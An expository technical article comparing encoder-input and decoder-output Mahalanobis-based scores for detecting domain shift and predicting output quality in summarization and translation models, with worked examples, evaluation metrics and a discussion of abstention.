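# Encoder input density versus decoder output density in conditional text generation models

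## Encoder-decoder models, domain shift and abstention

A conditional language model is a neural network that generates an output text from a source text, such as a summary from a news article or a French sentence from an English one. Developers train the model on pairs of sources and outputs from a particular place, often a single publisher, but users give it whatever text they have. On unfamiliar material the output tends to get worse, sometimes much worse, and the user gets no warning. This has led to interest in abstention, where a system that could recognise a bad case before the reader sees the result could withhold the output or switch the feature off.

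Many conditional language models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source into hidden states, which are lists of numbers, one list per word or word fragment. The decoder then produces the output from hidden states of its own. Researchers can compare either set of states with those of the training data to measure how unfamiliar a case is, which gives an input score from the encoder and an output score from the decoder. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) first compared the two scores, for summarization and translation. Later studies do not all favour the same score.

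### One article through the model

Ren and colleagues' test articles include a news story about a law student in Alberta who left his headlights on all day and returned to find a kind note from a stranger and a battery charger. Their summarization model is a Transformer, a design introduced in Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues' *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

The software first cuts the article into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each, adding information about its position. The vectors then pass through the encoder's layers. In every layer each position gathers information from all the others by a calculation called attention. The layer computes three vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one position's query with every key (a dot product), divides by the square root of the key's dimension d, and turns the results into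 weights that add up to one. The position then receives the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A small network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer repeats the whole process. Attention in the encoder runs in both directions, so the state for "headlights" near the top of the story can include information about the charger mentioned later. The last layer outputs one state per source token. PEGASUS-large, the model that summarized this article, has 16 encoder layers, and each state has 1,024 numbers. It would encode a 500-token article as 500 lists of 1,024 numbers.

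The decoder builds the summary one token at a time. Its layers resemble the encoder's, with two differences. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so each output position draws only on itself and what came before. And each layer has an extra step, cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder while the keys and values come from the encoder's final states. That is the route by which the article's content gets into the summary. From the decoder's last hidden state a final calculation derives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and runs the decoder again, until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole output y₁…y_T for a source x is the product of the single steps:

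p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁…y_{T−1}, x)

For the headlights story the result was a sensible sentence about a Canadian student and a very friendly note.

The encoder's states depend only on the source and are computed before generation begins. The decoder's states also depend on every word generated so far. An early mistake therefore affects all later steps, and the decoder's states should differ when a summary has gone badly wrong. The input embedding is the average of the encoder's final-layer states over the source tokens, and the output embedding is the average of the decoder's final-layer states over the output tokens. Both scores are computed from these embeddings.

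### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the evidence comes from four named models and one plain Transformer. Developers usually pretrain such models on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune them on pairs of inputs and outputs for a specific task. PEGASUS, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *PEGASUS* (2019), is a summarization model with 568 million parameters. Its pretraining removes important sentences from a document and has the model generate them from the remaining text, a task similar to summarizing. BART, from Lewis, Liu and colleagues' *BART* (2019), learns to restore deliberately corrupted text. Liu, Gu and colleagues' *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) extends the same training to many languages with mBART, which is used mainly for translation. T5 treats every language task as turning input text into output text.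 It learns by filling in randomly removed stretches of C4, a corpus of about 350 million web pages, and its largest version has 11 billion parameters.

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS for summarization and trained a Transformer-base, a small standard model with 512-dimensional hidden states, for English-French translation. They used the C4 corpus, which was built for T5, as general text, but did not use T5 itself. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) used a 77-million-parameter T5 for question answering, BART-base (139 million parameters) for summarization and mBART-large (611 million) for translation.

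Decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoders outside specific structured tasks, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). A decoder-only model processes source and output as one sequence in a single stack of layers, so it has no separate encoder from which to take an input embedding. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, attribute the shift mostly to the success of the GPT models rather than to any weakness of the older design. In their comparison, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, encoder-decoders did about as well as decoder-only models after instruction tuning. Work on encoder-decoders continues, for instance with *T5Gemma 2* (2025). But in a benchmark of text generation from structured data, *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), T5 and T5Gemma 2 are the only encoder-decoders among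 the models with a published design.

So the findings on input and output scores concern small encoder-decoder models. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work with decoder-only models too, but did not test any.

### Near and far shift

In machine translation, a domain usually means text from one specific source, which may differ from other domains in topic, genre, style or formality. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), which gives this definition, also shows how much translation quality can drop when the domain changes. A German-English system trained on medical texts scored 39.4 BLEU on medical texts (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100), but 3.9 on law texts and 0.6 on the Koran. A system trained only on software manuals and similar texts translated a film subtitle meaning "Look around you" as "Switches to paused". *Toward domain-specific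 machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) still lists domain mismatch as an open problem.

An example is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training data. Most of this work on summarization trains on XSum, a set of 227,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Ren and colleagues class other news as near shift, and dialogues and personal stories as far shift. They made the division by judgement, then checked it by measuring how much vocabulary each test set shares with the XSum training data. This is the number of distinct words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. They also paid crowd workers to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets from 1 to 5, then divided the ratings by 5.

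| Dataset | Material | Relation to XSum | Shared vocabulary | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (test part) | BBC news | training domain | 32.4% | 0.70 |
| CNN/DailyMail | news from two publishers | near shift | 31.1% | 0.62 |
| Newsroom | news from 38 publications | near shift | 28.8% | not rated |
| ForumSum | forum conversations | far shift | 18.0% | not rated |
| Reddit TIFU | informal personal stories | far shift | 17.2% | 0.45 |
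| SAMSum | casual chat dialogues | far shift | 10.4% | 0.38 |

News articles are clearly separated from the other text. But CNN/DailyMail is barely further from the XSum training articles than XSum's own test articles are, which makes it hard for any detector to tell the two datasets apart.

For translation, the training data come from WMT, a yearly translation workshop whose main test sets are news stories, and the shifted sets are law, medical, Koran, IT and subtitle texts. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) lists the German-English versions. The IT domain consists of text from GNOME, KDE, PHP, Ubuntu and OpenOffice, and the law domain consists of JRC-Acquis, a body of EU legislation. Ren and colleagues did not sort the shifted sets into near and far, noting that single sentences vary less than whole documents.

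Although the law texts are labelled out-of-distribution, they share more of their vocabulary with the training data than a held-out part of the training domain does (48.8% against 45.4%). The model also translates them best of all, scoring 0.78 on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the held-out part and 0.49 for the Koran. The label describes where a text came from, so a text can be out-of-distribution and still resemble the training data.

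### Is it from another domain, and is the output bad?

A method that flags unfamiliar cases could be used to detect whether a case comes from another domain (shift detection) or to predict whether the output is bad (quality prediction). A system that abstains needs quality prediction, and shift detection is useful to it only to the extent that domain shift is correlated with bad output.

Domain shift and poor output need not occur together. A summarizer trained only on BBC news might receive a CNN report of a football match, with the result in the opening line, and summarize it well. A system that rejected every out-of-domain input would discard that good summary. The same summarizer might receive a BBC report of an appeal court overturning a conviction and write that the court upheld it. A shift detector would correctly not flag the article, since it is in-domain, and the reader would receive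 the false summary.

Inputs with the same domain label can produce outputs of very different quality. The headlights story comes from CNN/DailyMail, and raters gave its summary 0.8. Another story from that dataset is about a man in Kansas City who fled the police into a creek in his underwear. The model summarized it as "All images are copyrighted", and raters gave that 0.2. Ren and colleagues chose both examples from the extremes of their quality predictor, so the pair doesn't show how common such contrasts are.

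On average, though, shift does lower quality, so it is tempting to treat the two tasks as one. Vazhentsev and colleagues found lower quality on shifted data in every setting they tried, but the size of the drop varied widely. On Reddit comments, their English-German model fell from 30.9 to 11.0 BLEU, while their English-Russian model fell only from 31.0 to 24.4. Such comparisons are less reliable for summaries because each dataset has its own style. A one-sentence XSum-style summary will overlap poorly with the multi-sentence summaries of CNN/DailyMail even when it is accurate, so Ren and colleagues relied mainly on human ratings for summarization.

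A score computed from hidden states measures whether those states are unusual, not where the input came from or how good the output is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this mismatch cannot be fixed. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' internal features overlapped so heavily with the cats' that a distance-based detector did barely better than chance. Their evidence comes from classifiers, which only need to keep the information that separates a few labels. A summarizer or translator has to carry far more of its source through to the output, so the objection probably applies less to these models. It is still a reason to test each score separately on shift and on quality.

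### AUROC, FPR95, Kendall's tau and perplexity

The usual measure for shift detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD case scores higher than a random in-domain case. Suppose three in-domain articles score 1, 2 and 5, and two shifted ones score 3 and 6. The shifted article scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that in-domain cases tend to score higher than OOD cases.

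A working system needs a cut-off, which AUROC does not use. FPR95 is the share of OOD cases the system accepts when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of in-domain cases. For example, if the cut-off accepts 19 of 20 in-domain articles and 3 of 10 OOD chat dialogues, the FPR95 is 0.3. Lower is better. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same score. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) tested a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples, using PEGASUS's encoder states. On Reddit TIFU its AUROC was 0.945, yet at the 95% cut-off it accepted 51% of the Reddit posts. A few unusual in-domain articles are enough to raise the cut-off that far.

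Because quality is a matter of degree, these studies evaluate quality prediction with a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of output pairs that the score and the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a score ranks four summaries A, B, C, D from best to worst and raters give them 5, 3, 4 and 1, only B and C are in opposite orders, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Researchers first reverse the sign of the unfamiliarity score, because a high score should go with low quality. Few of the values that Ren and colleagues report exceed 0.4. Ties aside, a tau of 0.3 means that the score and the raters put 65 pairs in 100 in the same order, which is useful but far from reliable.

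Perplexity is an alternative to the input and output scores, not a metric for evaluating them. It measures how improbable the output is under the model, averaged over tokens. If a two-token output has probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 1/0.25, or 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes those probabilities. It detected domain shift poorly, but within the training domain it does carry information about output quality. A score taken from the hidden states is worth using only if it improves on perplexity.

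## How the input score and the output score are computed

The input and output scores come from the same calculation on different embeddings. Ren and colleagues use three measures of how far an embedding lies from those of known texts: the Mahalanobis distance (MD), the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) and a binary-logit score. Vazhentsev and colleagues use MD and one variant of it.

### Averaging the states

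Suppose a source has L tokens, with final encoder states h₁ to h_L, and the output has T tokens, with final decoder states g₁ to g_T. The two embeddings are then:

z = (h₁ + … + h_L) / L (input embedding)

w = (g₁ + … + g_T) / T (output embedding)

However long a text is, it becomes a single point, in a space of 1,024 dimensions for PEGASUS-large and 512 for the translation Transformer.

Averaging makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it loses the individual tokens. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of two tokens in two dimensions. Familiar sequences have one token near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar ones have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No unfamiliar token is near a familiar one, but both kinds of sequence average to about (0, 0), so a distance based on the averages can't separate them.

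### Mahalanobis distance

To say that a point is unusual, one first needs a description of the usual points. Ren and colleagues take 10,000 articles from the XSum training data, compute their input embeddings and fit a Gaussian to them, which is the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It has two parts. The mean μ is the centre of the embeddings. The covariance matrix Σ records how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together:

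μ = (z₁ + … + z_N) / N

Σ = [(z₁ − μ)(z₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (z_N − μ)(z_N − μ)ᵀ] / N

For 1,024 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, so fitting it takes many examples. With 1,024 or fewer examples, the matrix would have no inverse and the next step would fail. For translation, Ren and colleagues use 100,000 sentences for 512 dimensions, which is well above the minimum.

The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding is:

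MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The formula is easier to understand after a rotation of the axes. For any covariance matrix there is a set of perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary without correlation. If l₁ to l_d are the distances from the mean along these directions, and λ₁ to λ_d the variances, then:

MD(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the total in a direction with variance 1, but only 1 in a direction with variance 9, where deviations of that size are normal. With squared Euclidean distance, it would add 9 in both cases.

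An ordinary in-domain article has an MD well above zero. If the embeddings followed the fitted Gaussian, each of the 1,024 directions would add 1 to the MD on average, so a typical article would score about 1,024, give or take 45. A single MD is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with those of other articles.

The formula comes from the density of the Gaussian, that is, how likely the Gaussian makes each region of the space. Its negative logarithm is:

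−log p(z) = (d/2) log 2π + ½ log |Σ| + ½ MD(z)

Here |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a single number that measures the overall spread. The first two terms are the same for every z, so only the last one affects the ranking. Sorting articles from lowest to highest MD therefore sorts them from most to least probable under the Gaussian. This is why researchers speak of input density and output density.

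This all assumes that the embeddings are approximately Gaussian, which they may not be. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the lengths of image classifiers' feature vectors vary so much that they severely violate this assumption. MD can still rank cases usefully when the assumption fails, but it then corresponds only loosely to the true density.

The method started in image classification. Lee et al. (2018) fitted one Gaussian per class to a classifier's internal features, with a single covariance matrix for all classes, and scored an image by its distance to the nearest class, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They chose Gaussians because, if each class is Gaussian and all share a covariance, the resulting class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier, which the network already is. With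 a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the distance reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's own confidence.

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the distance to Transformers that sort users' requests to a dialogue system. On a dataset with 150 kinds of request, it reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's confidence. A second version, which ignores the classes and measures the distance to one overall mean, performed about as well and degraded less when training data were scarce. That version is very close to the input MD of a summarizer, which has no classes. But the argument that justifies the Gaussian for softmax classifiers does not carry over to averaged encoder or decoder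 states, so in text generation the Gaussian is only a convenient choice.

### Subtracting the distance to general text

MD adds up deviations in every direction, including directions that have nothing to do with the domain. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) showed how this can hide a shift in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it with similar photographs from CIFAR-10. Along the 120 directions with the largest variance, the CIFAR-10 photographs lay clearly further out than the CIFAR-100 ones. The two sets hardly differed along the remaining directions, but those directions still added a large amount to every image's total, and the AUROC was only 0.75.

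To fix this, they fitted one more Gaussian to all the training images, regardless of class, and subtracted the distance to it from the class distance. The two distances are nearly equal in the directions the classes share, so they cancel there. The subtraction raised the AUROC to 0.81. In a simulation where only one direction carried information, it raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

The subtraction helps more when there is more irrelevant variation to remove. For an image Transformer with only general pretraining, it raised the AUROC on the same pair of datasets from 0.67 to 0.80. After the model was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, plain MD reached 0.94, and the subtraction lowered this to 0.93. According to the 2021 paper, fine-tuning had already removed most features that do not separate the classes. A summarizer keeps more of its source, so fine-tuning probably leaves more irrelevant variation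 for the subtraction to remove.

A summarization dataset has no classes to pool, so Ren and colleagues needed a different background for text generation. They used a broad external corpus: 10,000 documents from C4 for summarization and 100,000 sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text, for English-French translation. They chose ParaCrawl because their translation model works on single sentences, whereas C4 consists of whole documents. With MD₀ for the distance to the background Gaussian, the score is:

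RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

The output RMD uses the same formula, with w in place of z and Gaussians for outputs. A high value means the example is further from the training domain than from general text, after allowing for how widely each varies.

The 2021 version took the background from the classifier's own training data, so it needed no outside data. But the version for text generation requires choosing a corpus to represent text in general, and the score depends on that choice.

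### Which texts go into each Gaussian

The complete method has four Gaussians, two for the encoder and two for the decoder. For summarization, Ren and colleagues use these texts:

| | Encoder states (input score) | Decoder states (output score) |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain Gaussian | XSum articles | human-written summaries of XSum articles |
| Background Gaussian | C4 documents | the model's own summaries of C4 documents |
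| Case to be scored | the new article | the model's own summary of it |

The encoder column contains only source texts, while the decoder column includes both human-written and model-written text. For a summary that the model did not write, the software feeds the reference output into the decoder, as in training, and records the decoder's final-layer states. For the background and for new cases, the model generates the text itself.

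Ren and colleagues give two reasons for using decoded outputs in the background. First, web pages in C4 have no reference summaries, and paying people to write thousands of them would be expensive. Second, a model may write badly when given unfamiliar text, and a background that contains these failures contrasts more strongly with good human summaries. Ren and colleagues also decoded the background for translation, where only the second reason applies because ParaCrawl already pairs its English sentences with French ones.

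Because of this asymmetry, the output score is sensitive to differences in style between the model and human writers. The model's style probably differs a little from that of BBC journalists, so even a good summary of a BBC article probably lies somewhat outside the in-domain Gaussian, which describes human writing, and somewhat closer to the background Gaussian, which describes the model's. This need not hurt shift detection, because the model also writes the in-domain test summaries. If all scores rise by the same amount, the AUROC does not change.

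If the model outputs a copyright notice when given an ordinary BBC article, the output embedding may be far from the human summaries and close to the failed outputs in the background data. The output score would then be high even though the article is in-domain, whereas the input score would be the same whatever the model wrote. Either unfamiliar content or unfamiliar writing can therefore raise the output RMD, which may be part of why studies that fit the score on different texts disagree.

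### An example in two dimensions

A small example shows how much the subtraction can change. Let the in-domain Gaussian have mean (0, 0), with variance 1 in the first dimension and 4 in the second. Let the background Gaussian have mean (2, 0), with variance 4 in both. The dimensions are uncorrelated, so each distance is a sum of two fractions.

The point (0, 4) is at distance 0²/1 + 4²/4 = 4 from the in-domain Gaussian. Its distance from the background is (0 − 2)²/4 + 4²/4 = 5, so its RMD is 4 − 5 = −1.

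The point (1.5, 0) has an in-domain distance of 1.5²/1 + 0²/4 = 2.25 and a background distance of (1.5 − 2)²/4 + 0²/4 = 0.0625, so its RMD is about 2.19.

The point (0, 4) is less familiar by MD, but (1.5, 0) is less familiar by RMD, and by a clear margin. The measures disagree because both Gaussians have the same mean and variance in the second dimension. That dimension might represent something like sentence length, if sentence length varied just as much in BBC news as in web text generally. The point (0, 4) is unusual only in this dimension, so its deviation adds 4 to both distances and disappears in the subtraction. The point (1.5, 0) deviates less, but in the direction from the training domain to general text.

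Written out for any point (x₁, x₂), the score in this example is:

RMD = x₁² − (x₁ − 2)²/4

The RMD no longer depends on x₂. This removes noise, but it can also remove a real sign that an input is unusual. The point (0, 100) is fifty standard deviations from both means in the second dimension, and its MD is 2,500, but its RMD is −1, the same as at the centre of the training domain. If the in-domain variance in the second dimension were 5 instead of 4, the point's RMD would be −501, which would make it look extremely familiar.

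RMD therefore measures whether a case resembles the training domain more than it resembles the background, not how closely it resembles either. With a background as broad as C4, few real articles should lie far outside both Gaussians. For input that resembles neither the training domain nor the background, such as a corrupted file, it would be sensible to check MD as well.

### Why zero is not an exact boundary

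Ren and colleagues suggest reading a negative RMD as relatively in-domain and a positive one as OOD. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but zero is not exactly the point at which the two Gaussians are equally likely. Write p_in for the in-domain density and p₀ for the background density, and subtract one log-density from the other. The terms with 2π cancel, which leaves:

log p₀(z) − log p_in(z) = ½ RMD(z) + ½ log (|Σ_in| / |Σ₀|)

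Half the RMD is thus the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a constant that depends on the two determinants. The densities are equal when

RMD(z) = log (|Σ₀| / |Σ_in|)

and this is zero only if the two determinants are equal. A broad corpus will usually be more spread out than a single news source, which puts the true boundary above zero.

In the two-dimensional example the determinants are 1 × 4 = 4 and 4 × 4 = 16, so the boundary lies at log 4, or about 1.39. The point (1, 0) has an RMD of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and would be classified as OOD under the rule of thumb, but the in-domain density there is about 1.4 times the background density. The two points compared earlier fall on the expected sides. The in-domain density is 3.3 times the background density at (0, 4), and the background density is 1.5 times the in-domain density at (1.5, 0).

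The gap can be much larger in a real model, because the constant adds up over all the dimensions. If the background varied only 10% more than the training domain in each of 1,024 directions, the boundary would lie at 1,024 × log 1.1, or about 98. Adding a constant to every score does not change their order, so it does not affect AUROC or any other measure based on ranking. It does affect where a developer should place a cut-off, however, and setting it from the scores of held-out in-domain articles, as FPR95 does, is safer than setting it at zero.

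### The binary-logit score

Another method is to train a classifier to tell in-domain embeddings from background embeddings. Ren and colleagues use logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant. The total is the logit, the logarithm of the odds that the embedding belongs to the background. They use the logit as the score, so a higher score means that the case more closely resembles the background. One version of the classifier takes input embeddings, and the other takes embeddings of decoded outputs. The output classifier lacks the contrast between human and model writing that is built into the output RMD if its in-domain examples are decoded too.

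Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) used a related idea in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. They fine-tuned a language encoder to separate unlabelled in-domain text from samples of books and Wikipedia, then used its features to detect unfamiliar text. Ren and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only the small classifier on top.

The binary-logit score looks quite different from RMD, but the two are closely related. If the classifier's two sets are equally large, Bayes' rule turns the odds into a ratio of densities. If both sets are also Gaussian, the formula from before applies:

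logit(z) = log p₀(z) − log p_in(z) = ½ RMD(z) + ½ log (|Σ_in| / |Σ₀|)

Now suppose the two Gaussians have the same covariance matrix Σ. The determinants are then equal and the constant disappears. Each of the two distances inside the RMD also contains the term zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z, the only part with a squared z, and this cancels too. What remains is a weighted sum plus a constant:

logit(z) = (μ₀ − μ_in)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z − ½ (μ₀ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ₀ − μ_inᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_in)

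When the covariances are equal, the RMD has the form of a logistic regression, so the binary-logit score corresponds to half the RMD and zero is the boundary. The two scores will still differ in practice, because logistic regression learns its weights directly from the labels without estimating a mean or a covariance.

When the covariances are unequal, the two scores can rank points very differently. In the example, the average of the two covariance matrices has variances 2.5 and 4, and putting these into the last formula gives a linear score of 0.8x₁ − 0.8. This ranks the two original points as RMD does, with −0.8 for (0, 4) and 0.4 for (1.5, 0). A third point, (−3, 0), is three standard deviations from the in-domain mean, on the side facing away from the background. Its RMD of 9 − 6.25 = 2.75 makes it the least familiar of the three, but its linear score of −3.2 makes it by far the most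 familiar. A linear score rises in only one direction, so any text that departs from BBC news in the direction opposite to ordinary web text gets a low score, as if it were familiar.

But a linear score is much easier to estimate. For PEGASUS-large, the logistic regression has 1,025 parameters, while the two Gaussians used to compute one RMD have more than a million in total. Ren and colleagues describe RMD as having higher capacity, but that helps only if there are enough examples to estimate the covariances well. The derivation does not show which score works better on real text.

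### Computing cost, and when each score is available

Once the Gaussians are fitted, scoring a new case takes little extra compute, because the model already computes the hidden states when it runs. An MD for 1,024 dimensions takes about a million multiplications, and an RMD takes twice that. PEGASUS-large uses roughly 100 billion just to encode a 500-token article.

Vazhentsev and colleagues timed several methods on English-German translation of ordinary and scrambled news sentences. The translation itself took 150.3 seconds. Besides MD, they tested robust density estimation (RDE), which compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions and then estimates the covariance in a way that outliers affect less.

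| Method | Extra time for encoder states | Extra time for decoder states |
|---|---|---|
| MD | 2.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| RDE | 14.6 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

MD added 1.3% to the running time on the encoder side and 0.3% on the decoder side. The difference between the sides means little because the encoder timing has a margin of ±2.9 seconds. For question answering with T5, MD added 0.7 seconds to the 730-second running time on either side. An ensemble, which runs several separately trained models and compares their outputs, took 9,533 seconds on the translation task.

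The paper's text gives the additional overhead of these methods as 18 to 20%, which does not match its own timings. The figure seems to be a ratio of total running times rather than an overhead. Runs with MD or RDE took 151 to 170 seconds in total, which is 18 to 20% of the 834 seconds that a single model needed in another set-up, where the scores came from output probabilities.

These timings start after the model has finished translating, so they leave out the one-off work of fitting the Gaussians, which takes more computation for the output score. The input score requires one encoder pass over each in-domain and background text. The output score also requires running the decoder over each reference output, which is fast because the text is already known, and generating a new output for every background text, which is slow. In Ren and colleagues' set-up, that means generating 10,000 summaries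 or 100,000 translations before deployment.

The input score is also available earlier than the output score. It is ready as soon as the encoder finishes, so a system that abstains based on it can skip generation, which is usually slower than encoding. The output score requires the complete output, so the system has to generate the whole summary and hold it back before deciding whether to abstain. An application that shows words as the model produces them could use the output score only to retract a summary that the reader has already seen.

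## The theoretical case for each score

The output score takes more computation than the input score and is available later, so it is worth computing only if it detects something the input score misses. There are good reasons to think it does for bad outputs, but the input score seems better for detecting domain shift.

### Why shift should show in the encoder

Domain shift is a property of the source, so decoding doesn't affect whether the input score detects it. The output score can easily miss it when decoding leaves out the unusual parts of the source. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that XSum articles average 455 tokens and their summaries 26, so much of what makes an article unusual may be missing from its summary.

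Answers to questions are shorter still. When Vazhentsev and colleagues asked T5 for the capital of Romania, it answered Bucharest. They then shuffled the question into "of name of capital the the? is Romania", and T5 answered Chișinău, the capital of Moldova. That is wrong, but it looks like a normal answer, and nobody could tell from it that the question was scrambled. The encoder's Mahalanobis distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.02 for the original question and 0.62 for the shuffled one. (The table lists the same figures for an unrelated question about Donald Trump's children, so one of the two entries is probably a mistake.)

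### Why failure should show in the decoder

The decoder's states also depend on the words the model has written, so they may reflect a summary that goes wrong. Ren and colleagues found that output scores detected shift better in summarization, while input scores detected it better in translation. They suggested that output scores may do better in summarization because bad summaries, such as repeated text or irrelevant sentences, look very different from reference summaries. The in-domain Gaussian describes reference summaries, so a bad summary should lie far from it.

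The copyright notice seems to fit this well. Ren and colleagues describe "All images are copyrighted" as a common failure when their XSum-trained model summarizes articles from another publisher. The model wrote it for the Kansas City story and for one about a man in Dorset who found a skull-shaped crisp in his packet. But they chose these examples using a combination of perplexity and output RMD, so the examples do not show how much the output score contributed.

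A stock sentence like this also stands out only if it is rare among the reference outputs. If a model had learned the sentence from its training summaries, the output Gaussian would include it and the score could be low.

The conjecture is also weak because it explains only half of the result. Bad translations should look unlike reference translations too, yet the input score did better in translation.

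### Does the output side carry extra information?

Since the decoder states depend on both the source and the output, it is tempting to conclude that they contain more information than the encoder states. For a model that decodes deterministically, this is wrong. Let H stand for all the encoder states of a source x, and G for all the decoder states. Hofmann and colleagues write the relation between them as two functions:

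H = φ_enc(x)

G = φ_dec(H)

The decoder sees the source only through H. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, involves no chance, and neither does beam search, which keeps several promising partial outputs and returns the best. H therefore determines the output text, the decoder states and their average w. For any property D of the case, whether its domain or its quality rating, it follows that:

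I(D; w) ≤ I(D; H)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal detector with access to all the encoder states would do at least as well as any detector that uses the output embedding.

The input score uses only z, the average of the encoder states, so it falls short of that ideal detector. The output embedding is a function of all the encoder states, H, so it can preserve differences that averaging removes. Suppose that one source has the two encoder states 1 and −1, in a single dimension, and another has 0 and 0. Both average to 0, so they get the same input score. Now let the decoder attend to these states with a query of 1, using each state as both key and value. For the first source, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the result is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. For the second source, the result is 0, so the decoder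 separates the two.

We cannot tell from theory alone whether I(D; w) is larger or smaller than I(D; z). With deterministic decoding, the decoder adds no new information about the case, so any advantage of the output score must come from summarising the encoder states better. Because the decoder is trained to predict the next word, it should preserve what matters for the output and may drop signs of the domain that don't affect it. That would favour the output score for predicting quality and the input score for detecting shift.

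Unlike the input score, the output score uses reference outputs to fit its Gaussian. These outputs add no information about the case being scored, but without them there would be no way to tell that a copyright notice is an odd summary.

Sampling changes the argument for quality but not for shift. A model that samples picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the output embedding depends on H and on the random draws. The draws have nothing to do with where the source came from. Once H is known, the output embedding still adds nothing about the domain:

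I(domain; w | H) = 0

Decoder output density has an advantage for predicting quality, because raters judge the text that the model produced. Suppose a model samples two summaries of the same court report, one saying that the court overturned the conviction and the other that it upheld it. Both summaries get the same input score, but their decoder states differ and could in principle show which one is wrong. Existing experiments mostly do not test this advantage. Ren and colleagues' translation model used beam search, and Vazhentsev and colleagues had to resample their test questions to get error margins for T5, because repeated runs would have given identical scores.

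### Familiar and unfamiliar sources and outputs

The source and the output can each be familiar or unfamiliar, which gives four combinations. The table shows how the two scores should behave in each combination if they work as intended.

| Source | Output | Example | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | familiar | a BBC court report, summarized in normal BBC style but with the verdict reversed | low | low |
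| familiar | unfamiliar | an ordinary BBC article, for which the model repeats one phrase over and over | low | high |
| unfamiliar | familiar | the shuffled question about Romania, answered "Chișinău" | high | low |
| unfamiliar | unfamiliar | a question in Russian, answered with fragments of words | high | high |

The first two examples are hypothetical. The others come from Vazhentsev and colleagues, who give encoder distances for them but no decoder distances, so whether those outputs are familiar is a judgement based on reading them.

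In the Russian example, Vazhentsev and colleagues asked T5 two questions it had answered correctly in English, the one about Romania and one about which country owns Tahiti. T5 returned "естар умни" and "лександр едеране", which are not words. The encoder distances were 0.94 and 0.82. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the network falls back on a default based on token frequency when the input is so unlike its training data. An uncertainty score based on the model's own probabilities did not flag either answer. It was 0.03 for both, lower than the 0.10 for "Bucharest".

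Their English-German model failed in another way. Given the French sentence "Son côté humain est ressorti", raconte-t-il ("His human side came out," he says), it copied the French unchanged. The uncertainty based on its probabilities was only 0.05, while the encoder distance was 0.97. Copying probably keeps uncertainty low because each next word is easy to predict after the first few. This model was also a version of mBART, which is pretrained to restore corrupted text in many languages, a task close to copying. French output should be easy to tell from German references, but the decoder was also pretrained on French, so its states may be less unusual than the text.

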